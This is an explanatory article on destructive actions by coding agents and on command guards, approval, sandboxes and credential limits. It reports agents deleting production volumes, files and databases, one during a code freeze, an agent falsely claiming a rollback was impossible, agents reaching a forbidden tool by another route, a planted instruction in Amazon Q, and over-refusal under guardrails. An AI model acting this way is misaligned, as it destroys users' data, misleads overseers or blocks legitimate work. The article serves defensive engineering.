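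Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane, who had created it to manage web domains, says Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. They agree that this token could delete a production volume.

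They also describe the backups differently. Railway's *Backups* documentation says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane quotes that sentence. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies elsewhere. Since the incident, Railway has delayed API deletions by 48 hours and has also delayed backup deletions.

A list of forbidden shell commands would almost certainly have allowed the request, because the agent sent it with a common web request program that developers need constantly. The operation's name in the request contained the word "delete", so a list that covered Railway's operations could have caught it. Even then, the text would not have shown whether the volume belonged to staging or production, because the request identified it only by a string of letters and digits.

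When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote the "confession" in his title, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had broken every principle it had been given. A language model generates such a reply from the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion and Crane's question, so the reply cannot establish what caused the call. However, the agent also quoted a rule that can be checked. The rule forbids destructive Git commands, such as force-pushing, and Crane says it matches Cursor's documented instructions. Read literally, it did not cover a request to a hosting provider.

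Other Railway customers could not count on the same recovery. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that this API operation deletes immediately and permanently. In the later *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for the help PocketOS had received. This customer had dropped the contents of a database but not its volume, which a 48-hour delay on deleting volumes does not prevent. A reply explained that the PocketOS safeguards did not apply.

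### 48,000 files behind a set of links

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files. The details are specific and consistent, but all the coverage comes from that one post, which the developer has since deleted.

The developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. TechRadar reports that the agent was told to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. For the eleventh, the agent had to remove an old test copy of the project and replace it.

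The test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location. These led back to the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent had written its own Python cleanup script, with protection against following symbolic links, a similar type of link. It did not cover junctions, so the script followed them and removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds.

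The developer used Git, but Git keeps its history in a folder inside the project, and the script deleted most of that too. Only an index of 7,221 file paths survived, without the files' contents. Commenters suggested recovery software and Windows snapshots, but TechRadar reports no successful recovery. A copy of the repository on another machine would have preserved whatever the developer had last sent there.

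A guard that checked shell commands against a forbidden list would probably have found only an instruction to run a Python script. If it had also read the script, it would have found a command to delete a test folder, which was part of the job. To recognise the danger, the guard would have had to check on the disk where the 614 folders led.

### A comparison that emptied a database

The loss of 28 July 2026 involved Prisma, a tool for managing databases. Prisma records each change to a database's structure in a file called a migration. To work out what structure the migrations should produce, it can replay them in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that the tool resets a manually configured shadow database at the start of a run. It warns users not to use the real database's address for the shadow database, because that could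 delete all their data.

According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to a personal project's production database to repair its structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the production database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma dropped all 22 tables. Here too, the original source is the developer's Reddit post, although Madden, who writes for Prisma, also mentions the case.

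Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison settings, and its users and reviews. Prisma then rebuilt the database structure from an outdated set of migrations, so two tables missing from those migrations disappeared altogether. Backups restored some of the data, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources.

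The command's name gives no hint of deletion. Prisma has its own list of commands to withhold from agents. It blocks a forced reset by a coding agent until the user consents, and Prisma (2026) announced on 17 July that this check also covered `prisma db push` when the agent accepts data loss in advance. Eleven days later, the agent emptied the database with a different command, so Prisma's list would not have helped. The text included the production address, but a guard could have detected the problem only if it could identify that address as production.

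The developer had authorised the agent to use the database, but not to destroy its contents. These two kinds of authorisation are easy to confuse when the same credential permits both.

A Railway customer, azarapersi, made the same mistake while running the same comparison. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi does not mention an agent but says the command emptied the database of a live business. Unlike the other user, azarapersi had no backups, and Railway's support system replied that it could not restore the data.

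### Replit and Amazon Q

Two older incidents shaped much of the discussion about agents and deletion. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it erased the contents of the production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin described the loss publicly as it happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

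The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data. This is a good reason to treat an agent's account of an incident as generated text, even when it sounds contrite.

According to the agent's explanation, the loss came from a command that updates a database to match the project's code. Madden describes such commands as development tools that delete any data that no longer fits. If that explanation is right, a blocklist of shell deletion commands would not have caught the command. The same update on a development database would have been routine. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones.

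In July 2025, an outside attacker inserted instructions into a released version of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, for a popular code editor. The attacker wanted the agent to erase the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the version and said that the inserted code had failed to run because of an error and that no customer resources were affected.

This is the case where a list would probably have helped most. The instructions openly asked for deletion and referred to standard commands for removing files and cloud resources. If the agent had followed them, a guard covering both the shell and Amazon's cloud tools could have recognised at least some of the resulting commands.

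### How much the text revealed

Four of these five incidents caused a known loss: PocketOS, the 48,000 files, the July 2026 database and Replit. As far as the accounts show, none of the four involved a command that an ordinary blocklist of shell commands would contain. Of the four, only the PocketOS request specified a deletion, and a guard would have needed rules covering Railway's operations to detect it. The instructions planted in Amazon Q were the easiest to recognise, but they reportedly never ran.

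The target was decisive in all four losses. The agent acted on a production volume, a live folder or a production database when the task required changing something else or nothing at all. At PocketOS the credential also mattered, because a token limited to web domains could not have deleted a volume. How much each owner permanently lost depended on which copies survived.

Five incidents are too few to estimate how often a command's text is enough to show that it is destructive, and the selection is skewed because nobody writes an article about a plain deletion command that a guard blocked. The case of the folder named with a tilde shows that ordinary deletion commands can do serious harm, so a list of them is still worth having. But to stop losses like the four above, a guard would need to check which databases are in production, where a folder leads, what a token permits and whether a backup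 would survive the command.

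## How a command guard decides what to block

A command guard decides mainly from the text of a proposed command, which often doesn't show which database or folder the command will affect. Four open-source guards for coding agents (Destructive Command Guard, CC Safety Net, Leash and omamori) analyze the text differently and reach different decisions on some everyday commands. AgentTrust, a research system, is a useful comparison because its author measured how often it misses harmful actions.

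### From proposed command to verdict

*destructive_command_guard* (Emanuel and Gordon, 2026) describes a guard that began as a Python script and now works with several agents, including Claude Code and Codex. A hook passes each proposed tool call to the guard, which extracts the command. The guard immediately allows any call to a tool other than the shell.

The guard then normalises the command, which means rewriting equivalent forms into one. For example, an agent can call Git by its short name or its full location on disk. The guard removes the location so that one rule covers both.

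A single line can chain several commands, and one command can contain another for a second shell to run. The guard has to split the line and check every part, because a destructive command can follow a harmless one. Destructive Command Guard also marks which text the shell will execute and which is only data, so it allows a search through a manual for the phrase `git reset --hard` but blocks the same phrase as a command.

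Agents also embed short programs in commands. If the guard finds signs of one, it extracts the program and parses it with a grammar for its language, looking for calls that delete files. If the extracted text is a shell script, the guard sends the commands inside it through the whole process again.

Finally, the guard compares each part with its rules. To save time, it first looks for keywords such as `git` and skips the rules if it finds none. Its core rules are 34 safe patterns and 16 destructive ones. The guard allows a command that matches a safe pattern, denies one that matches a destructive pattern, and allows one that matches neither. The verdict is only useful if the harness runs the same command that the guard read.

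In a sample trace from the developers, the guard blocks a hard reset, which discards uncommitted changes, in 12.9 microseconds. *omamori*, a guard for macOS, takes about 1 microsecond to block a command and 57 to allow one, according to its documentation. These are the developers' own measurements of the check alone. Starting the guard as a separate program takes longer, according to omamori's documentation, but the delay is still too short for a user to notice.

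### Three ways to read a Git command

`git checkout -b new-layout` creates a branch and switches to it, keeping any uncommitted edits. `git checkout -- report.txt` starts with the same two words, but it replaces the file with the version Git last recorded, so any later edits disappear.

The simplest way to tell the two commands apart is to match text patterns. But as kenryu (2026) points out in *cc-safety-net*, a wildcard rule against everything that starts with `git checkout` blocks both. Destructive Command Guard avoids the false block by checking its safe patterns first. The branch command matches a safe pattern and runs. The file command matches only a destructive pattern, so the guard denies it.

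Patterns depend on how a command is written, so a pattern for two options in one order can miss the same options in reverse. Emanuel and Gordon wrote patterns for the common variants, but someone has to think of each variant in advance.

A guard can instead parse the command into its program, subcommand, options and arguments, as CC Safety Net does. In the first example, CC Safety Net finds the program `git`, the subcommand `checkout` and the option `-b`, which creates a branch. In the second, it finds a double dash, which marks what follows as file names, so it classifies the command as one that will discard edits. Leash also parses commands. According to hoop.dev's *Block what your AI agents shouldn’t do*, Leash treats three spellings of a command that deletes the user's home folder as the same intent.

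A parser has to know the syntax of every program it checks, and even then some commands are ambiguous. If `git checkout` is followed by two names and no double dash, the second may be a file that Git will overwrite. CC Safety Net blocks that form. Its custom rules can also misread a value attached to a short option as several more options, which may cause a false block.

Neither method checks whether report.txt has uncommitted edits. If it has none, the destructive command changes nothing. A guard can find out by inspecting the repository as well as the command text. With its context option on, omamori checks for uncommitted changes before a hard reset and only logs the command if there are none. It does not do this check for `git checkout -- report.txt` because none of its seven built-in rules covers that command.

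CC Safety Net has an optional mode that allows discarding edits in a linked worktree, a second working copy of a repository that developers often treat as disposable. Destructive Command Guard allows it during a rebase, when Git moves commits onto a new starting point, because discarding edits is a common way to recover from a failed rebase. A rebase in progress seems a weaker sign that edits are disposable, since a developer can have valuable edits then too.

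The guard can also use a second model to assess a command. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives a model the proposed action and asks it to rate the action's reversibility, data exposure, effect on the system, risk to credentials and departure from the task's scope. Such a model would presumably allow the new branch as routine development. It could judge the file command by whether the user had asked to discard the edits, which a text pattern can't take into account. But the guard must give the model the user's request, and the model can still judge wrongly.

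### What the agent hears back

When guards block a command, they return a reason, often with a safer command, because an agent given only a refusal has to guess what it did wrong and may try another way to do the same thing. For a hard reset, Destructive Command Guard suggests `git stash`, which saves the edits first. For a force-push, it suggests a variant that won't overwrite commits the developer hasn't seen. CC Safety Net tells the agent to ask the user for explicit permission and have the user run the command.

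A guard's suggestions also need checking. When Destructive Command Guard blocks a command that drops a database table, it suggests `TRUNCATE` for cases where only the data needs to be deleted. `TRUNCATE` keeps the table's structure but deletes every row, and the guard's own PostgreSQL rules list it as destructive. An agent trying to rebuild the table's structure could follow the suggestion and lose all the data.

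The message should also leave out instructions for lifting the block, because an agent with a shell might follow them. Emanuel and Gordon keep the commands for granting exceptions out of the message that Codex shows to its model. An agent cannot switch off omamori's built-in rules by editing the configuration file.

Leash blocks commands that are clearly catastrophic and requests confirmation for those that might be legitimate, such as a force-push. Confirmation suits a force-push because the harm depends on whose branch it overwrites.

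Some of omamori's rules modify a command instead of blocking it. When an agent tries to delete a folder, omamori moves the files to the macOS Trash, and it saves uncommitted edits before carrying out a hard reset. The agent can continue, and the user can restore the deleted files until someone empties the Trash. This works well when the guard cannot determine whether the user still needs the files. It works less well if the agent was deleting files to free disk space, because files in the Trash still take up room.

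### Different rules for the same deletion

Command guards differ on whether an agent may delete a folder inside its project. Destructive Command Guard blocks the usual recursive, forced deletion everywhere outside temporary folders, so it also stops the agent from harmlessly clearing out downloaded dependencies. CC Safety Net 1.0.6 allows the same deletion anywhere below the current folder, which avoids the false block but also lets the agent delete uncommitted source code.

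With its context option, omamori comes closer to testing whether the loss matters. It logs deletions from a list of folders that software can regenerate, and blocks deletions from a list of protected folders, such as `src/` and `.git/`. It also resolves links before comparing a path with the lists, which would have mattered in the case of the 48,000 files. The lists rely on conventional names, so a team that keeps its only copy of something in a folder called `target/` would have to change them.

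Coverage outside files and Git varies too. Destructive Command Guard has more than 50 rule packs for databases, cloud services, payment systems and other tools, but only those for files, Git, PostgreSQL and Docker are on by default. The Railway pack covers requests to delete a storage volume, the operation that erased PocketOS's data, but a team has to switch it on.

CC Safety Net has since added protection for files that hold secrets. Version 2.7.10, described in kenryu's *cc-safety-net* (2026), blocks access to SSH keys, cloud credentials and `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. It applies these rules to the agent's file tools as well as the shell. A guard that checked only shell commands would not stop the agent from opening a password file with its file-reading tool.

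### AgentTrust's design

Yang built AgentTrust for four kinds of failure:

- An agent destroys something by accident, for example because of a planning error.
- It reads or prints credentials that its task doesn't require.
- It leaks data through a series of steps that each look harmless.
- It proposes a dangerous command in a disguised form.

A text normaliser deals with disguised commands. It has nine rewriting methods, including filling in the values of variables, decoding escaped characters and joining words that quotation marks have split. It only edits text and never runs any of it, since running it could cause the damage that the guard is meant to prevent. The rules then examine the original command and all the rewritten versions. If V is the set of these versions, the result is

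verdict = max { severity(v) : v in V }

The strictest result therefore applies. An extra rewriting method can cause a false block, but it cannot turn a block into a miss.

AgentTrust uses 42 patterns to detect risky features and 170 rules to assign one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A command with a warning still runs, while a command marked for review goes to a person or a second policy, much like "ask" in other guards. Another component records the session's earlier actions and checks for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it to an outside address.

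### How AgentTrust performed

Yang tested the system on two sets of cases. The first has 300 actions, divided equally among file operations, network access, code execution, credential exposure, data exfiltration and system configuration. Yang made many of the dangerous actions resemble harmless ones so that simple keyword matching would do badly. Yang alone assigned the correct verdicts, using a rubric based on whether an action's effect can be undone, how far it reaches and whether credentials are involved. The rubric does not cover whether someone authorised the action.

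The second set has 630 actions: 188 harmless, 98 that deserve a warning and 344 dangerous. About 95 of them are disguised. Yang wrote this set after finalizing the rules for version 0.4, but then added rules for cases the guard had missed and kept those cases in the test. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the amended rules would handle new cases, as Yang acknowledges.

In the table, a miss is a dangerous action that the system allowed or only warned about. A false alarm is a harmless action that received any verdict except allow, including a warning. Each cell shows the result for the 300 cases and then for the 630.

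| Method | Correct verdicts | Misses | False alarms | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 text patterns | 49.3% / 37.9% | 88.4% / 85.2% | 0% / 0% | 0.05 / 0.03 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | 44.7% / 55.1% | 0% / 0% | 96.2% / 98.4% | 3,558 / 4,315 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 82.3% / 85.1% | 2.3% / 1.7% | 7.5% / 3.2% | 1,345 / 1,271 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.0% / 95.4% | 5.4% / 6.4% | 2.3% / 2.1% | 1.72 / 2.04 ms |
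| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0% / 90.5% | 0.8% / 0.3% | 9.0% / 4.8% | 1,461 / 8.6 ms |

The short list of patterns raised no false alarms but missed more than four in five dangerous actions. NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit that Yang adapted from controlling chatbots, missed none because it flagged almost every action. AgentTrust's rules gave the most correct verdicts. However, the table shows that DeepSeek-V3 alone missed fewer than half as many dangerous actions as the rules did, which contradicts Yang's claim that AgentTrust improved on both model-based alternatives on every measure. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

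In the combined version, AgentTrust keeps every block from its rules, sends all other actions to DeepSeek-V3 and applies the stricter of the two verdicts. On the first set, this reduced misses from 7 of 129 dangerous actions to 1 and increased false alarms from 3 of 133 harmless actions to 12. Yang recommends the combination where mistakes are irreversible and the rules alone for everyday development.

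Most commands in real use are harmless, so the false alarms add up. At the rates from the first set, 500 harmless commands would cause about 11 false alarms with the rules alone and 45 with the model added. The true numbers are probably lower, because Yang chose harmless cases that look dangerous. The combined version's median of 8.6 milliseconds on the second set understates the delay in ordinary work. More than half of the actions in that set are dangerous, and the rules block most of them without calling the model. In ordinary work, nearly every command would go to the model and take about 1.6 seconds.

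For the second set, Yang gives a headline accuracy of 96.7% but lists 95.4% in the comparison with other methods. Accuracy is about 99% for harmless actions, 96% for those that deserve a warning and 93% for dangerous ones. Weighted by the number of cases, these average about 95.3%, so the lower figure seems more reliable. On the first set, accuracy rises from 95.0% to 97.0% if AgentTrust also loads four rules that recognise made-up website names in the test. Yang rightly excludes those rules from the main result.

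Yang also switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the normaliser, misses on the second set rose from 6.4% to 15.7%, so it helps with the disguised commands in that set. Switching off the component that remembers earlier actions cut the running time from 1.77 to 0.22 milliseconds but left every accuracy figure unchanged, because every test consists of a single action. The results therefore provide no evidence that AgentTrust can stop a leak spread over several steps.

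The guard's performance depended mostly on its rules. An early version with 22 rules scored 44.3% on the first set, and the next version, with 68, scored 94.0%. But Yang developed the rules using that set, so some of the gain may come from fitting them to its cases. The results would be more convincing if someone outside the project had assigned the labels or supplied a fresh set of commands.

### Listing what to forbid or what to permit

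All five guards are denylists, which means they let a command run unless a rule forbids it. An allowlist permits only what is listed and refuses everything else or sends it to a person. Leash also has a list, although hoop.dev claims it has "no denylist to evade" because it parses what a command does. The list contains forbidden intents instead of forbidden spellings, so Leash can recognise a listed intent in an unusual spelling, but not an intent that nobody listed.

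A denylist makes sense if nearly all of a coding agent's commands are harmless, the worst accidents tend to take a few familiar forms, and developers remove a guard that keeps interrupting them. In that case, a short list of blocked commands prevents many of the worst accidents with few interruptions.

The second premise is the weakest. None of the four known losses described earlier came from a command on an ordinary shell blocklist, and Yang's 50 patterns missed most dangerous actions. Both lists may have been too short, since 170 rules missed only about 6%. But a longer list helps only with tools that somebody has studied, not with a new program whose deletion command nobody has listed yet.

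An allowlist handles the new program better. If a team can list in advance the commands a task needs, the guard can block everything else, and nobody has to predict every way a command could cause harm. Claude Code's Manual mode works roughly like this. According to Anthropic, a command that matches no rule needs approval by default.

One objection to allowlists is that the tools needed for coding work are hard to list in advance, because fixing a single bug may require some the team didn't expect. Allowing more tools reduces the number of approval requests but weakens the protection. A second objection is that permitting a program may permit too much. A rule that allows everything beginning with `git` allows both the command that creates the new branch and the one that loses report.txt. Permission to run a project's tests also allows any code in those tests to run. An allowlist therefore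 needs to specify subcommands and options, and even then it can't control everything a permitted program does.

A denylist and an allowlist work well together. The guard can deny commands that are known to be destructive, allow a specific set of routine ones and ask a person about the rest. For a coding agent, many commands will be on neither list, so the team has to decide how many questions its developers will tolerate. An agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask, so the team has to decide in advance whether the guard should block a command when nobody answers.

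### Failing open or closed

A guard can also fail to reach a verdict because it can't parse the command, runs out of time or crashes. The command then runs if the guard fails open and is blocked if it fails closed. This choice is separate from the choice of list. For example, AgentTrust allows a command that matches no rule, but sends a command for review if an internal error prevents a proper check.

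Leash fails open, meaning that it lets a command run when it can't parse it. hoop.dev gives this reason: "A guardrail must never brick the agent it protects." Destructive Command Guard also fails open by default, and any command that takes longer than 200 milliseconds to analyse runs with a warning in the log. When it cuts an analysis short, it may still quickly search for the most dangerous patterns. Users can make it block inline programs that it can't parse or can't extract in time.

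Emanuel and Gordon argue that blocking a legitimate command causes more disruption than missing a dangerous one. They also write in the same documentation that a few extra prompts are acceptable while lost work is not. The two statements can be reconciled if the first applies to commands the guard can't analyse and the second to commands it recognises. But a failed analysis doesn't make a command less likely to be destructive, so their argument must also assume that commands the guard can't analyse are very rarely harmful.

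A simple calculation shows how rare they would have to be. Let p be the chance that such a command is destructive, L the loss if it runs, and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Failing closed is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a needless stop wastes one minute of a developer's time and a destructive command wastes a working day of 480 minutes. Failing closed, which means blocking commands the guard can't analyse, is then better if more than about one in 480 of those commands is destructive. For a production database, the loss from a destructive command is much larger, so the threshold is much lower. An attacker who can influence the commands also raises the share that are destructive, because the attacker can try to make a destructive command hard to analyse.

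The best objection to failing closed is that a fault in the guard can stop all work, and people may then uninstall it. In version 1.0.6 of CC Safety Net, an invalid file of custom rules kept commands blocked until someone repaired it. In version 2.7.10, the guard falls back on safe defaults when a configuration file is broken, so the agent can continue. This seems a sensible compromise for a configuration error, because the built-in rules still apply. However, a team that had written a rule for its own deployment tool would presumably lose that rule until it fixed the file.

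A guard can't apply even its built-in rules to a command it can't read. Version 1.0.6 of CC Safety Net allows such a command by default and blocks it in strict mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user when it can't fully analyse a shell command, even if an allow rule covers part of it. If a developer is at the keyboard, a prompt is less disruptive than a refusal. For an unattended agent with access to production data, the guard should probably fail closed, blocking any command it can't read. It can usually fail open, letting the command run, if the agent is working on a disposable copy of a project.

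### Programs and effects that no rule foresees

Any program can delete data, including one the agent has just written. Destructive Command Guard examines inline programs, which are written into the command itself, but not scripts that the agent runs from disk. Omamori's developers decided not to examine inline programs, on the grounds that these had caused no real incidents in the tools they support. That reason looks weaker now that a Python cleanup script in Claude Code has reportedly deleted the 48,000 files, although that happened on Windows, where omamori doesn't run.

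An allowed command can also have unexpected effects. Committing in Git is normally safe, but a commit can include the wrong files. A test run can reset whichever database is named in the project's settings. A coding agent has to commit work and run tests, so a guard has to allow both despite the risk.

The developers differ in how much protection they claim. Emanuel and Gordon assume a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes, and they acknowledge that a determined attacker can get past their guard. The omamori documentation states that agents cannot disable or bypass its protection, but it also lists disguised commands among the things its analysis cannot detect. The tool's protection of its own settings is still useful, but it doesn't stop harmful commands that the rules don't cover.

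## How blocking differs from instructions, approval and confinement

People often confuse a guard with four other protections, which can stop a harmful command that the guard misses or reduce the harm. Written instructions set out what the agent must not do. Approval lets a person decide whether a command runs. Confinement in a sandbox restricts the files and networks that a command can reach while it runs. Limits on damage, such as narrow credentials, separate backups and delayed deletion, reduce the loss if a harmful command goes through.

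### Written instructions

An instruction can cover behaviour that a guard could not recognise from a command. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent changes the test so that it no longer detects the bug. The change looks like any other edit, so a guard rule is unlikely to match it. An instruction not to weaken tests can work here because the model has the developer's request in its context. But the instruction relies on the model to follow it, with no outside check.

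Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) write in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that, in their experience, agents sometimes disobey an instruction, apologise and soon disobey it again. Such anecdotes don't establish how much instructions help on average, which two other 2026 papers tried to measure.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, derived instructions from 461 records of faulty runs by coding agents. They turned each record into a conditional rule that specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, what to do instead and at which stage of the work. After merging overlapping rules, they had 15 guardrails. Under the guardrail for the weakened test, the agent must fix the code and leave the test alone unless the task calls for changing it. The agent loads only the guardrails for the kind of work it is about to do. They are only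 text for the model and don't intercept any action.

Dai and Wang evaluated the guardrails on 100 other tasks. Each task had several steps, one of which was a trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times without the guardrails and three times with them.

| Result | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
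|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Correct response to the trap | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task completed correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Abnormal actions include editing unrelated files and claiming success without evidence, so the figures cover much more than destructive commands. The guardrails prevented most of this behaviour, but more than a quarter of the runs still contained some. The drop in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, but the evidence of over-refusal is much clearer. In 58 runs with the guardrails, the agent gave up work it could safely have done, which never happened without them.

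All the tasks came from a collection of known failures, and all the runs used the same code repository, so 69% is not the rate to expect in ordinary work. The three reviewers could also see which runs had the guardrails. Their close agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions as a defense against malicious requests. Before deployment, a model uses known attacks or recorded failures to write a security policy of up to 10,000 characters. The policy lists warning signs, such as particular commands and file locations, and instructs the agent to refuse a harmful request outright instead of carrying out a milder version. It stays in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation, for the whole session.

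Wu and colleagues wrote the policies using half of RedCode, a public set of harmful tasks for coding agents, and tested them on six models using the other half. Without a policy, 67.4% of attempts to make an agent run something harmful succeeded. A general policy written from known attacks reduced this to 43.6%, and reduced the average severity of the malware that agents wrote from 3.37 to 0.58 out of 10. When the policy covered only the type of attack used in the test, 14.5% of attempts to make an agent run something harmful succeeded. But a team with a general-purpose coding agent seldom knows the type of attack in advance, so the 43.6% figure is more relevant.

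A general policy written from recorded failures did slightly better, with 40.1% of attacks succeeding, but much of this result came from GPT-oss-120B, where only 7.4% succeeded, compared with 46.7% across the other five models. GPT-oss-120B refused almost none of the requests, but most of its attempts to carry them out failed. When the same requests were reworded with an invented persona or scenario, the six-model average rose to 47.8%. Wu and colleagues did not tailor the rewording to the policy, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

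The policies appear to interfere little with ordinary work. On 731 harmless programming tasks, those written from known attacks led to safety refusals in at most 0.14% of cases on average. The worst of the policies written from failures made one model refuse 16.3% of the tasks. Wu and colleagues recorded only refusals, not whether the agents could still complete the tasks.

Wu and colleagues' 0.14% is based on the model's replies to harmless tasks, while Dai and Wang's 19.3% is based on whole runs that contained a trap. An agent that correctly refused the trap and then dropped the rest of the job would count as over-refusing only in Dai and Wang's study. A team that adds security instructions should probably expect few refusals on harmless tasks, but more abandoned work when part of a task looks suspicious.

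### Approval by a person

With approval, a person decides whether a tool call runs, based on the approval prompt and what they already know. The harness enforces this by holding the call until the person answers. A developer may know that a colleague still needs the data in a test table, which a guard could not detect from the command or the disk.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Reading each prompt takes time and nearly every command is harmless, so a developer who approves everything has little reason to change the habit until something goes wrong.

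Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

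Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may never have read the prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the post announces that an automatic reviewer will replace most of these prompts. Still, so few testers rejected the command that a team shouldn't count on prompts to catch a dangerous one.

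Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are presumably safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans may contain more to object to, and people probably also use more judgement when they are asked rarely and about the work as a whole.

A team can therefore get more out of approval by asking for it less often. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup in which Codex works freely inside its project folder and asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Vyskočil and colleagues let the agent save any number of versions in a local copy of the repository, and the developer reviews the result before sending it to the real one. They admit that this review is not trivial, especially if the agent has hidden something.

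Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have defaulted to auto mode, in which a second model, rather than a person, reviews tool calls. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Confinement in a sandbox

A sandbox checks which file or network address a running program tries to reach, and the operating system refuses anything outside the limits, however the command is worded. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that were forbidden to use the `git` command and reached Git through a Python script. A guard with a rule against the command could miss the script, but a sandbox that made the repository read-only would stop changes by either route.

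A sandbox would also have helped when Claude's cleanup step deleted Sebastien Guillemot's home folder. If the operating system had let Claude write only inside the project folder, the cleanup might still have deleted the project, but not the rest of his home folder.

By default, Codex runs local commands in a sandbox, where they can write only to the project and temporary folders and have no network access. The `.git` folder, which holds the project's saved history, is read-only. In the cloud version, Codex removes any secrets configured for the environment before the agent starts work.

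In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on. Commands can then write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and they can contact a new site only after approval. They can read most of the computer, which Anthropic warns includes credential files unless the user denies access to them. The sandbox blocks changes to the settings files that define hooks, so a sandboxed command cannot switch off a guard by editing them. But it protects only part of the `.git` folder, so a command can still delete the saved history.

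The Claude Code sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools, hooks and local servers that provide extra tools run outside it. If a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In Manual mode, the user normally has to approve the retry, but if an existing rule allows the command, it runs without a prompt. If the computer lacks software that the sandbox needs, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Administrators can turn off both the retries outside the sandbox and this fallback.

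Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok, an open-source environment that runs the whole agent, including its file tools, in a container. The container was not enough, as they had initially assumed it would be, because the agent also needs to download software, send its code somewhere and log in to its model provider. Each of these creates a way out of the container. Terok adds a firewall that refuses outgoing connections by default, a local copy of the repository for review, and a vault that keeps credentials outside the container.

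The paper describes Terok's design but doesn't test it against attacks, so it gives no figure for how much Terok stops. The design also assumes that nothing escapes from the container. Sandboxes also take work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring, and a developer in a hurry may allow more than the task requires.

### What a valid credential lets through

A sandbox can control where a request goes, but what the request can do there depends on the service that receives it. If a team lets its agent contact a hosting provider and gives it a token that can delete storage volumes, a deletion request would leave the sandbox as permitted traffic. The deletion request at PocketOS could have passed through a sandbox in this way. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever credentials and network access its environment provides.

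Claude Code's network filter checks a site's name but by default doesn't examine encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a request to read a volume from a request to delete one. For the same reason, it can miss leaks. In Anthropic's example, allowing all of github.com could let an agent send private data there.

Hiding the credential from the agent prevents theft but not misuse. Terok's vault inserts the real key after a request leaves the container, so the agent never sees the key and cannot publish it. The request still has the key's full authority.

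Databases are particularly hard to sandbox, because most database software can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests running scripts that need a database outside the sandbox, with the user's full access, and requiring approval each time. Several of the worst known losses involved production databases, yet an agent working on one may have no sandbox.

### Limits on damage

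Narrow credentials, separate backups and delayed deletion don't depend on a judgment about whether a command is dangerous, so they also protect against commands that the guard missed or a person approved by mistake.

A narrow credential limits which requests a service will accept. If a database account can only read, the database will refuse a deletion whether it comes from a shell command, a script or any other tool. Terok generates a separate key for each project's repository, so a stolen key exposes only one project. Narrowing credentials takes more work than installing a guard, which takes minutes, because it means going through every service the agent uses. Some services also offer only broad credentials.

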